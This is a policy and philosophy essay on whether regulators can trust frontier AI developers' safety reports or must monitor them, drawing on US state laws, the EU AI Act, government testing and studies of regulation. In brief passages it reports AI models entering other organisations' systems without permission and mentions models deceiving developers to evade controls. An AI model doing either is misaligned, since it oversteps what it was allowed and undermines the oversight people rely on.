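Some cases of trust seem to involve no shared knowledge. One of Faulkner's examples is leaving a closed diary on a desk where one's partner will see it. Suppose the partner comes home tired and never notices the diary. It would be odd to say that the diarist hadn't trusted him, so ordinary usage supports Baier's view that people can be trusted without knowing it.

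Infants are another difficulty for Pettit's definition. Baier held that an account of trust should not require concepts that a child can't have, and a baby who trusts his mother isn't thinking about whether she knows that he depends on her. Faulkner responds by distinguishing trusting someone to do a particular thing, which involves such thoughts, from simply trusting them. He regards simple trust as more basic, although most philosophers take the opposite view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit's definition is about trusting someone to do a particular thing, so the baby isn't a counterexample. But officials may also simply trust a company they have dealt with for years, and the first step of the argument for monitoring doesn't allow for that.

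Faulkner illustrates simple trust with a story about a thirsty traveller who asks a homesteader for water from his well. The homesteader refuses and goes indoors, because dead livestock have poisoned the well and he is fetching clean water from a tank at the back. He does what the traveller needs rather than what the traveller expects. Similarly, a developer that knew how few inspectors an agency had might send it a warning that didn't fit under any heading of the quarterly summary. To do this, the developer would have to know that the agency depended on it, but not exactly what the agency expected.

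Hardin's interest-based account also requires less knowledge than Pettit's. A developer that values its relationship with an agency has a reason to get its summary right even if it doesn't know how the agency uses the summary. Officials can therefore trust the developer in Hardin's sense without telling it anything. But the developer must still think that a bad summary could harm the relationship, and it won't think so if it is sure nobody reads the summary.

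Hawley's commitment account is the clearest counterexample. On this account, officials who relied on the developer to stand by its summary trusted the developer, and the employee who copied the previous quarter's text let them down, even though she thought nobody would read it.

So the first step of the argument is too strong if it covers everything philosophers call trust. Pettit might not mind, since he admits to taking "some theoretical license" when he uses "reliance" and "trust" to mark distinct phenomena (Pettit 2004). Clark, whose thesis concerns trust in businesses, thinks the word covers various attitudes suited to different kinds of vulnerability. If he is right, no single definition is likely to fit them all.

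A weaker version of the step survives these examples. An agency's trust can make a developer's reports more accurate only if the developer knows, or at least suspects, that the agency depends on them, because people can't respond to a dependence they are unaware of. The diarist's secret trust may be real, but it does nothing to stop her partner from reading the diary. This weaker claim is enough for an argument about whether trust can partly replace checking, but it changes what the argument can conclude. If present arrangements don't make developers aware that regulators depend on their reports, regulators may still trust developers in Hawley's sense or Hardin's, but they can't count on that trust to improve the reports.

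## Whether today's laws and agreements create that knowledge

The second step of the argument for monitoring is that today's laws and agreements don't create the shared knowledge that trust requires. Developers know that some laws require them to file reports, but they may not know whether anyone relies on the contents. In the example of the confidential risk summary, the employee who copied the previous quarter's text knew that a summary was due, but not that the agency's inspections depended on it.

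Pettit's definition of trust, together with his condition that the trusted party must care what the truster thinks, suggests four questions to ask about each arrangement:

- Can the developer see that the regulator relies on its reports?
- Does the regulator know that the developer can see this?
- Does the regulator expect this to make the developer report more carefully?
- Does the developer care about the regulator's good opinion?

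### What three states require

New York and Illinois closely modeled their laws on California's SB 53, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, to follow their own frameworks, and to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

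Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

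The dates and figures below come from the texts of the laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
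| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
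| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contacts the developer must name | None | Three | Three |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended act, which requires no audit, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 1, 2027, it requires large developers to file a statement about themselves, and a year later they must have a framework and begin yearly independent audits. The act gives no starting date for incident reports, risk summaries or the ban on false statements, though both law firms give January 1, 2027 as its general effective date.

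New York and Illinois have copied California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. All three states also forbid large developers from misstating how well they follow their own frameworks. The ban on misstating risks applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones, those with annual revenues over $500 million. A company with revenues of $400 million could therefore break the ban without risking these fines. The fines are small even for large developers. A company just over the threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a single violation in California.

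The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Illinois adds its emergency agency to this list, but California omits its Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' own reports. In both states, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

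### Whether developers can see that the states depend on them

California and New York state in their laws that they depend on developers. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature declares that timely incident reports are essential for keeping the authorities informed, and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's findings are almost the same. Developers' lawyers read these laws closely, and legislators know that they do, so publishing the laws makes the states' dependence something close to common knowledge. The Illinois act has no such findings, but a developer could infer from the duties it imposes that the state needs the information.

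A developer will find it much harder to learn what any particular report is for. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't require anyone to read the quarterly summaries of internal risks. The office only has to provide a confidential channel for the summaries, protect them and restrict access to staff who need to know. The New York and Illinois laws don't require anyone to read the summaries either, so the employee who copied out an old summary could be working under any of these laws.

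None of the three states has to acknowledge a report, reply to it or tell the developer what officials did as a result. Developers will get some indirect feedback from yearly reports, which the Californian office must produce from January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York will start in 2028 and Illinois in 2029, and their reports will also include proposed changes to the law. A developer could learn from these reports that officials had read about its incident, but not which of its statements had mattered. The states don't have to mention the quarterly summaries in them.

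Developers may not know who will read their reports. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits. California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal reporting standard as a substitute for the state's incident rules. A developer that chose the federal standard would comply with those rules even if California never received its reports, though New York would still require copies.

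Illinois gives developers one hint about how their public model reports will be used. It wants the risk summaries in those reports to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", so developers can at least expect somebody to check the claims.

New York and Illinois also give officials better opportunities than California does to explain what they need. An official who has to agree to a reporting schedule will probably tell the company why she wants a summary by a certain date, and will know that she has told it. California lets the developer choose a reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing. The three contacts that New York and Illinois require should also make later conversations easier, but the law only requires them to receive inquiries, not to tell the engineers what the officials said.

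The laws' whistleblower rules come closest to reaching the engineers. In California and Illinois, a developer can meet its duty to inform employees of their rights by sending them a yearly written notice, and it must then make sure each of them acknowledges it. This is a good way to create common knowledge, but the notice only has to cover the employees' rights, not what the state does with their work.

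### Whether the states expect this to matter

The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that the state depends on developers for information, but it does not seem to have expected this dependence alone to make them report well. It notes that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and it concludes that reporting must be mandatory. Some developers had reported poorly even though they presumably knew that the public depended on them for information.

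The state may still trust some developers, since legislators have to write one law for careful and careless companies alike. The fines also seem too small to be the only reason officials expect accurate reports. Officials may be counting on companies' fear of bad publicity or their wish to be seen as responsible. But nothing in the laws suggests that officials expect a developer to take more care because they rely on that developer.

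Developers have more reason to care about their reputation with New York's office than with California's. The New York office can make rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so a company that annoys it may face more paperwork. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, and only the Attorney General can sue. A Californian developer might therefore care far more about the Attorney General's opinion than about that of the officials who read its summaries.

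### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the EU threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents to the office without undue delay.

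A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show this another way. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally submits a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their fundamental rights, property or the environment.

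Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

When the Commission makes such a request, it must state its purpose, and the AI Office may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The developer then knows why the Commission wants the information, and the Commission knows that the developer knows. No American state promises developers as much. But the rule applies only to formal requests, and a developer that files a routine model report has no right to hear what the AI Office did with it.

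The Commission also seems to want developers to value its good opinion. Its guidelines of July 2025 offer increased trust to developers that follow the Code, and encourage informal contact while a model is still in training. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so its good opinion may save developers money. This fits Hardin's interest-based account of trust better than Pettit's. The Commission may expect a signatory to be careful because carelessness is expensive, whether or not the signatory considers the officials who depend on it.

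### Voluntary testing by governments

Governments also learn about frontier models by testing them with the developers' consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this testing. Its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and provide for tests and joint research, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. By then, the center had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Officials did not say which models they had tested or what changes they had negotiated in the new agreements.

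President Trump made these reviews more formal in June 2026 with an executive order published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details just before a White House briefing that month, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

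The government has kept the framework confidential. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither side has to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. So companies at the briefing may know what officials are looking for, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer has been open with officials.

Even when testers examine a model themselves, they have to take the company's word for some things, such as whether the model they receive is the one it will sell and which safeguards it will add before selling it. A company can legally decline to take part, but if it takes part and lies, it may be committing a crime. A general federal statute prohibits knowingly making materially false statements to a government agency about matters within the agency's jurisdiction.

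The testers work with the company's staff, and both sides know that the testers have access only because the company granted it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of its Astra model "productive" and told Axios that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important. The government asks for access but does not require it, so officials must expect companies to have some other reason to agree.

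That reason could be the one Pettit describes, a wish to live up to the government's reliance on them, or it could equally be a wish to avoid stricter government control. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. A company that expected this had good reason to cooperate while cooperation was still voluntary. Pettit's condition that nothing else already forces the trusted party to comply is therefore only partly met.

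Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It is part of a government department, not a regulator. Developers let it test models by agreement, and no British law requires them to do so or lets the institute block a release. Its access therefore depends on the companies' continuing goodwill, or at least on their interest in looking cooperative.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The accord is two pages long. It calls for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety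 Accord*:

1. Controls inside the company track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The government does not appear in this list. The committee's reports stay inside the company, which does not have to publish its audit results and faces no penalty for ignoring the accord, as PYMNTS notes in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The accord therefore gives officials no self-reports to evaluate. In the text quoted by The Western Journal in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers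 and the public". The quoted text does not mention trust between companies and regulators.

Still, the government is openly relying on the companies to do what they signed. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said people needed to provide oversight and transparency, "and that's what these leaders are going to do". With the companies' leaders at the White House and reporters listening, each side had good reason to think the other understood that the government was relying on the companies.

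Trump gave two reasons for expecting the companies to comply. He called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that he was relying on a commitment, as in Hawley's account of trust. He also said that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that the companies would police each other. A person can believe both. Neither remark shows that Trump expected the companies to behave better because the government depends on them, although calling the accord morally binding comes fairly close.

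### How much shared knowledge there is

The table gives rough answers to the four questions. The government receives no reports under the accord, so the answers for the accord concern the government's reliance on what companies do.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see the reliance? | Does the government know this? | Does it expect this to matter? | Does the developer care about its opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
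| California | In general, but not for a particular summary | In general | Little sign of it | Perhaps more about the Attorney General's |
| New York | In general, and through its contacts | In general, and through the contacts | Little sign of it | Yes, since the office can add duties |
| Illinois | By inference from its duties, and through its contacts | Probably | Little sign of it | Probably |
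| European Union | Yes, when it receives a formal request | Yes, for those requests | Partly | Yes, partly because of the fines |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, partly for fear of regulation |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |

Someone who thinks regulators and developers already trust each other could point to the safety frameworks. A developer writes and publishes its own promises, and the three states can penalise it for breaking them. An official who relies on such a promise can say exactly what the company committed to, and on Hawley's account she needs little else to trust the company.

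However, the developer can change its promise without anyone's approval. Under all three state laws, it has 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification. Suppose an official decides not to worry about a model because its developer has promised to test it every month. The developer could switch to yearly tests, and she might not find out for four weeks. The developer would not have broken its promise, because the law holds it only to the current version of its framework. It may not have known that she was relying on the old version.

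Regular contact should help with this. There are few large developers, and each will normally file four risk summaries a year in each state, as well as a report with every new model. Officials and company staff who deal with each other this often can learn what the other side needs, even if the law doesn't require either side to state its needs.

But an informal understanding between an official and a developer may be lost when the official changes jobs. Several contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, by Ziosi and others, had moved by the time it came out in November 2026. One writer had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of the advisers to OpenAI. These moves could instead improve understanding between the state and developers. The guide discusses how officials should sort through information about incidents, so the writer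 now at Anthropic may have a better idea than most of how the state will use the company's reports.

Changes of government can end an arrangement. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of AI* required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the federal government. AGORA now lists the order as defunct. Trump came into office promising to free AI from government constraints but, according to Axios, changed course about 15 months later. A developer that had learned how one administration used its reports would have had to learn this again with the next. The testing institute, however, survived under a new name, and its continued work with the same companies is probably the best example of a lasting relationship in the United States.

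Companies also sometimes disclose more than SB 53 seems to require. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If nobody was hurt and the models weren't deceiving their developers, these probably weren't critical safety incidents under California's definition. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS, so they could not have exposed the companies. The developers must have had a reason to disclose other than California's fines. They may have felt that officials and the public depended on them to do so, but they may also have been concerned for their customers or afraid that the story would leak.

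The second step of the argument is therefore too sweeping. Most developers can see that governments depend on them in a general way, and governments know this, because legislators have written it into statutes and a president has announced it to the press. But developers usually don't know which decisions depend on which reports, and there is usually no sign that officials expect such knowledge to make developers more careful. The claim that regulators rely on self-reports without trusting them, in Pettit's sense, is most plausible for the quarterly summaries that go to California and least plausible for the voluntary tests, where developers and the government work together and the government has given itself no power to require testing.

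Officials could supply much of the missing knowledge without a new law. The Californian office could acknowledge each summary, tell the developer what it decided as a result, and ask the developer to pass this on to the people who did the tests. But a dishonest company could use the same information to keep inspectors away.

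## Whether monitoring is compatible with trust

An agency that tells a developer how much depends on the developer's risk summary is asking the developer to live up to that reliance. If the agency then sends an auditor to go through the developer's test records, the developer may wonder whether the agency was sincere.

The worry that monitoring is incompatible with trust rests on two separate claims. One is that an agency that checks on a company by definition doesn't really trust it, even if the company never finds out. The other is that knowing about the checks causes a company to become less forthcoming. The concern that monitoring will reduce candour depends on the second claim, which could be false even if the first is true.

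### Why checking seems to end trust

Baier compared trust to a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if the roots were healthy before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her remark with someone who trusts another person to drive the car straight home after work, but secretly follows to make sure. The driver notices nothing and goes straight home, but the follower seems to have stopped trusting the driver, because trust meant accepting a risk that the follower wouldn't accept.

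Arnon Keren explains the conflict in terms of precautions. In his view, a manager who trusts a colleague to lock the office sees his trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions against the door being left open. She doesn't weigh the trouble of driving back to check against the chance that he forgot, because she regards the matter as settled. An agency that trusted a developer's report in this way wouldn't consider running a test, whatever it cost.

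The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others don't let them prove their trustworthiness, and so can be disappointed by them but not betrayed. It also mentions people who, out of respect, refuse to monitor someone. This refusal is easier to admire in a friend than in an official. A parent who doesn't follow a teenager's car mostly risks the family's own property and peace of mind, while an official who waives an inspection risks the safety of people who haven't agreed to it. An agency may therefore have no right to decline to check, even if doing so is a mark of respect.

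Psychologists tend to see less conflict between monitoring and trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the philosophers' view with an influential definition by the management scholar Roger Mayer and his co-authors. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". An agency with a legal right to inspect a developer can trust it in this sense, provided the agency would be willing to depend on the developer without that right.

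Baltes and colleagues point out that constant monitoring can still reduce an employee's trust in an employer on this definition, because the employee may come to think less of an employer who is always watching. A developer might similarly stop trusting the agency that regulates it. This may affect the developer's candour more than the agency's own attitude does, because a company that expects officials to use everything against it has good reason to tell them little.

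### Checks that trust can survive

Someone who lends out a car can look out of the window to see whether it is back on time and still trust the borrower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that negligible monitoring is harmless and cites Faulkner's view that the danger lies in "too much reflection" on the relationship, though it notes that nobody has found it easy to specify how much is too much. An agency surely doesn't undermine trust by comparing a developer's risk summary for this quarter with the last one. But frequency can't be the only thing that matters, since one secret search of an employee's desk is worse for trust than a weekly phone call.

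The philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes more clearly between contingency planning and monitoring. Suppose parents buy extra insurance before letting their teenager drive the family car to a summer job. The insurance limits what they lose if he wrecks the car, whereas following him in a second car is meant to make him less likely to misbehave. Carter regards the insurance as a kind of contingency planning, which leaves trust intact, while following the teenager plausibly does not.

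The distinction doesn't depend on how much risk the parents remove. If the teenager has a 2% chance of wrecking the car and a wreck would cost his parents $10,000, their expected loss is $200. Insurance that cuts the cost to $1,000 reduces the expected loss to $20, and so would following him if this cut the probability to 0.2%. The parents are equally safe either way, but they act on a doubt about how he will drive only if they follow him.

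Carter's distinction is less clear if the insurer requires a device that records the car's speed and braking. The device comes with the insurance, but the teenager will probably drive more carefully because he knows it is there. Parents who follow him could also claim they want to be nearby with a first-aid kit. The distinction therefore applies better to the purpose of a safeguard than to the safeguard itself, and the person subject to the safeguard has to guess its purpose.

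An agency can trust a developer's honesty and still test its claims about what a model can't do, in case the developer's methods missed something. Convincing the developer that this is the reason is hard, because an auditor looking for honest mistakes would also find lies. Company staff may suspect that the agency is just being polite when it says it doubts only their methods.

### Emergency plans, insurance, audits and monitoring

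These distinctions sort the safeguards that a government might use against false or mistaken reports:

| Safeguard | Does it limit the harm? | Does it make a false report less likely? | Can the agency still trust the developer's honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plan for responding to an incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insurance that compensates victims | Yes, financially | Only if the insurer inspects the company or prices its conduct | Yes |
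| Audit of particular claims | Sometimes, if it finds an error before a model's release | Yes | Yes, if the audit is routine or looks for honest mistakes |
| Continuous monitoring of the company | Sometimes, by giving early warning | Yes | Only with difficulty |

A government can prepare for a large cyberattack without suggesting that any developer has lied about its models, just as a town can run a fire brigade without accusing anyone of arson. Insurance and legal liability both compensate victims, but liability also gives developers a reason to be careful, because they could be sued.

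Whether continuous monitoring is compatible with trust depends largely on what is being monitored. Software that checks an AI model for signs that it is evading its controls protects the developer as well as the public, so the developer may welcome it. An outsider who reads employees' messages is watching the company, much as the suspicious owner watched the driver. The last row of the table covers this second kind of monitoring.

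### Why honesty may earn no credit

Pettit objects to strong checks because he thinks trust can motivate people who want others to think well of them. Heavy checks and penalties can weaken this motive in two ways. They make the agency's reliance less of a compliment, since an agency that is going to test every claim is hardly making itself vulnerable to the company. They also give the company's good behaviour an unflattering explanation. If officials would certainly discover a false report and the penalty would ruin the company, they can infer from a true report only that the company doesn't want to be ruined. Because the company can foresee this, it can't expect honesty to improve their opinion of it, so it may do only what the law requires.

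Suppose two shops lose no money in a year. In one, a guard searches the assistant's bag every evening. In the other, the assistant keeps the takings in an open tin. The second owner has better evidence of the assistant's honesty, but only if somebody counts the money in the tin. Otherwise, the owner can't know whether any is missing, and the assistant gets no credit for leaving it alone.

One of Pettit's conditions for trust is that others can see whether the trusted party did what it was trusted to do, so his argument gives little support to an agency that never checks developers' reports. It is a stronger argument against severe penalties than against inspection. The arrangement that suits it best may be one in which lies tend to be discovered but fear of penalties is not the only reason developers are honest. SB 53 meets only the second condition, since its fines are small for large developers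 but the law by itself gives officials few ways to discover a false report.

Pettit's argument still applies in part when a law imposes the same checks on every developer. Officials who must audit every company express no opinion about any one of them, so no company has grounds to feel singled out, although the whole industry might resent the law. But an accurate report may still have an unflattering explanation, which is that the company was audited.

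Even if regulators audit every required report, a company can still earn credit for disclosing something the law doesn't require, such as telling an official about a strange test result. Legislators might take that opportunity away if they made every useful voluntary disclosure compulsory. They would have good reasons to do so, since companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time, but each new duty would leave companies with fewer ways to show that they can be trusted.

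### Experiments on the hidden costs of control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports a similar effect in a laboratory game. An agent chooses how much to do for a principal, who benefits and may impose a minimum before the agent chooses. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, even though a minimum would make a purely selfish agent do more. Most of those who did less said they saw the decision to impose it as a signal of distrust.

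Raising the minimum did not steadily raise or lower the principal's earnings. In a hypothetical group of ten agents, seven would freely give 20 points each and three would give nothing, for a total of 140. A minimum of 5 forces the selfish three to give 5 each but offends six of the generous agents, who now give only the minimum, so the total falls to 65. A minimum of 15 offends the same six just as much, but the total rises to 155. The weak rule is worse than no rule here because it gives offence without securing much in return. A token audit that annoyed a developer and could not detect a lie would have the same fault.

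Later experiments also found hidden costs, but suggested they were less important. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 subjects from different pools of students. Some people reacted badly to control, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum.

The same subjects also filled in a questionnaire about how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs. Their answers resembled those in the original study, although their behaviour in the game did not. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore ran the game with another 228 subjects, who received a flat fee whatever anyone did. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits. People therefore seem to show more resentment of control when no money depends on their choices.

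The findings also vary by country. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) suggest that institutions might affect how people react to control, but note a lack of systematic evidence. A result from students in one country may not hold for students in another, and it is even less certain to hold for corporations.

A frontier developer has far more money at stake than any student in these games. This makes it more like the subjects who played for real earnings, which suggests that control would usually do more good than harm. But a regulator depends on individual employees for much of what it wants to know. An engineer on a fixed salary may lose nothing by keeping a private doubt from a visiting official. She is a little like the subjects on a flat fee, so she might be more sensitive to signs of distrust than her employer is.

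That is only an analogy, and the games differ from regulation in other ways. The principal set a minimum level of effort for the agent and did not check whether the agent was telling the truth. The principal also made that decision personally, whereas a developer knows when the law requires an inspector to come on a fixed date.

### Australian nursing homes

Some of the best-known evidence on trust in regulation comes from 410 Australian nursing homes that government teams inspected in the late 1980s. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) combined the inspectors' findings with interviews with the homes' directors to examine whether managers abuse an inspector's trust or respond to it with goodwill. Compliance with care standards improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

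This result partly supports the opposing view about candour, since it suggests that suspicion can do harm. But inspectors visited all these homes, including those whose managers felt trusted, which is evidence that inspectors can check on people without making them feel distrusted.

It is less certain that the feeling of trust caused the improvement. Braithwaite also found that inspectors showed more distrust towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. Those homes might have done worse under any inspector. A manager who was already fixing problems may also have had a friendlier visit.

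A related study, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), avoids part of this problem by looking at the attitudes of the inspection teams. Compliance improved in homes visited by teams that favoured reintegrative shaming, which means plainly expressing disapproval of what managers have done while treating them as people who can do better. It fell by about as much in homes visited by teams that favoured stigmatising, which means treating managers as bad people. The results for tolerant, understanding teams were in between.

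However, shaming made no difference where the home and the inspection team did not depend on each other. Large AI developers and their regulators may come to depend on each other because they will interact repeatedly, but a developer and an auditor who visits only once probably won't.

The same group of homes also provides evidence for monitoring. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives and compared their expectations of being caught and punished with their compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that executives comply better when they think detection is certain, but no support for a similar effect from the certainty or severity of punishment. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, followed homes over time and again partly confirmed the effect of detection.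 The range of possible penalties was narrow, so the findings can't rule out that a much larger penalty would have mattered. They are still consistent with the combination of good detection and moderate penalties that Pettit's argument seemed to favour.

Nursing homes differ greatly from frontier AI developers. They were small organisations, and an inspector could talk to the person in charge and see the residents for herself. Australian regulation of nursing homes was also less formal than American regulation, and the industry rarely went to court. A Californian developer with a large legal department may respond differently to a friendly official. Complying with care standards also differs from being candid, since a home can improve its meals without telling an inspector anything she hadn't noticed.

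### Persuasion first and penalties later

Braithwaite concluded from the nursing homes that regulators should begin with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment when someone abuses that trust. He had already developed this approach, called responsive regulation, with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres in a 1992 book. They pictured it as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, because most cases should end there. Above it are warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and at the top, the loss of the company's licence to operate. Regulators move a company up the pyramid when it doesn't cooperate.

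Regulators start with friendly conversations, and the severe penalties they can escalate to are supposed to make those conversations work. Managers who know what the regulator could do have a reason to listen, and the regulator can be patient with them. Pettit would see a problem, since a threat in the background can also explain why a company cooperates. Braithwaite's results suggest that the threat doesn't rule out trust, because managers could feel trusted even by inspectors with formal powers, though those inspectors' sanctions were fairly limited.

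Responsive regulation also depends on the regulator finding out when a company has abused its trust. A nursing-home inspector can notice an unwashed resident, but an AI regulator who only reads self-reports may never discover a reason to escalate beyond persuasion, and will mistake successful deception for cooperation. The regulator therefore needs some verification even while relations are good.

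Starting with trust is also risky when the first failure could be a catastrophe. An inspector who trusts a careless nursing home too much can usually correct the mistake on the next visit, although residents may suffer in the meantime. Waiting for the first abuse of trust is a poor plan for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. It makes more sense for late paperwork or a badly explained test, where a regulator can safely begin with a polite request.

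Inspectors also have to decide whom to trust, and they may decide inconsistently or favour people they like. One later framework is meant to make these decisions more explicit. It combines five kinds of behaviour with information about the organisation's circumstances, but its designers left open whether using it would change how inspectors assess or penalise anyone.

### Routine checks

A shop that counts every till at closing time isn't accusing its cashiers of stealing. The count is the same for the newest employee and the manager's daughter, and if money goes missing, it can clear an honest cashier of suspicion. A middle position between constant suspicion and unchecked trust is that regulators should examine developers in this way, under rules that apply to all of them and with examiners who have no personal quarrel with any of them.

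Routine checks avoid the signal of distrust that the agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game complained about. Some economists expect control to offend people less in impersonal relationships, since a stranger who sets a limit hasn't withdrawn any friendship. Routine checks can also protect a developer that admits to a dangerous test result from losing customers to a rival that hid the same result. Thomas Hobbes held that people become less willing to follow rules if nobody enforces them on others, and companies could become less willing to be open for the same reason.

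On one view of what hearers owe speakers, developers can't reasonably object that a check insults them. The philosophers G. E. M. Anscombe and J. L. Austin thought that refusing to believe someone can be an insult. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sandy Goldberg argues that because we usually can't see speakers' evidence, we don't owe them belief, only a proper assessment of their authority on the subject. An agency that tests a developer's claim fairly, and accepts it if it passes, does what Goldberg thinks it owes the developer.

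A company can also ask to be checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who announces a plan to lose weight so that she will face public criticism if she fails. Philosophers disagree about whether such self-imposed constraints make a person trustworthy or only reliable. Either way, a developer that invites an auditor has little reason to see the audit as a sign of suspicion. The invitation is weaker evidence of honesty if the developer chose the auditor or expected the law to require an audit soon.

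Developers can prepare for routine audits. If a developer knows in advance which claims the auditor will test, it can make sure those are in order and neglect the rest. Random selection makes this harder, and a company chosen at random has no more reason to feel accused than one audited every year. Extra checks on a company that has misled officials do express distrust, and they should, because the company has given officials a reason for it.

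The opposing view is most persuasive when the checks reach informal discussion inside a company. If every developer had to let outsiders read its engineers' messages, the rule would be impartial and nobody would need to feel insulted, but engineers might still stop writing down half-formed worries that could look bad in a lawsuit. The company would then be less able to find problems, and the regulator would lose whatever the engineers might have told it. Treating everybody equally doesn't prevent this harm, because it comes from exposure. This is a reason to check test records and finished claims before private conversations, and to set clear limits on how officials may use what they find.

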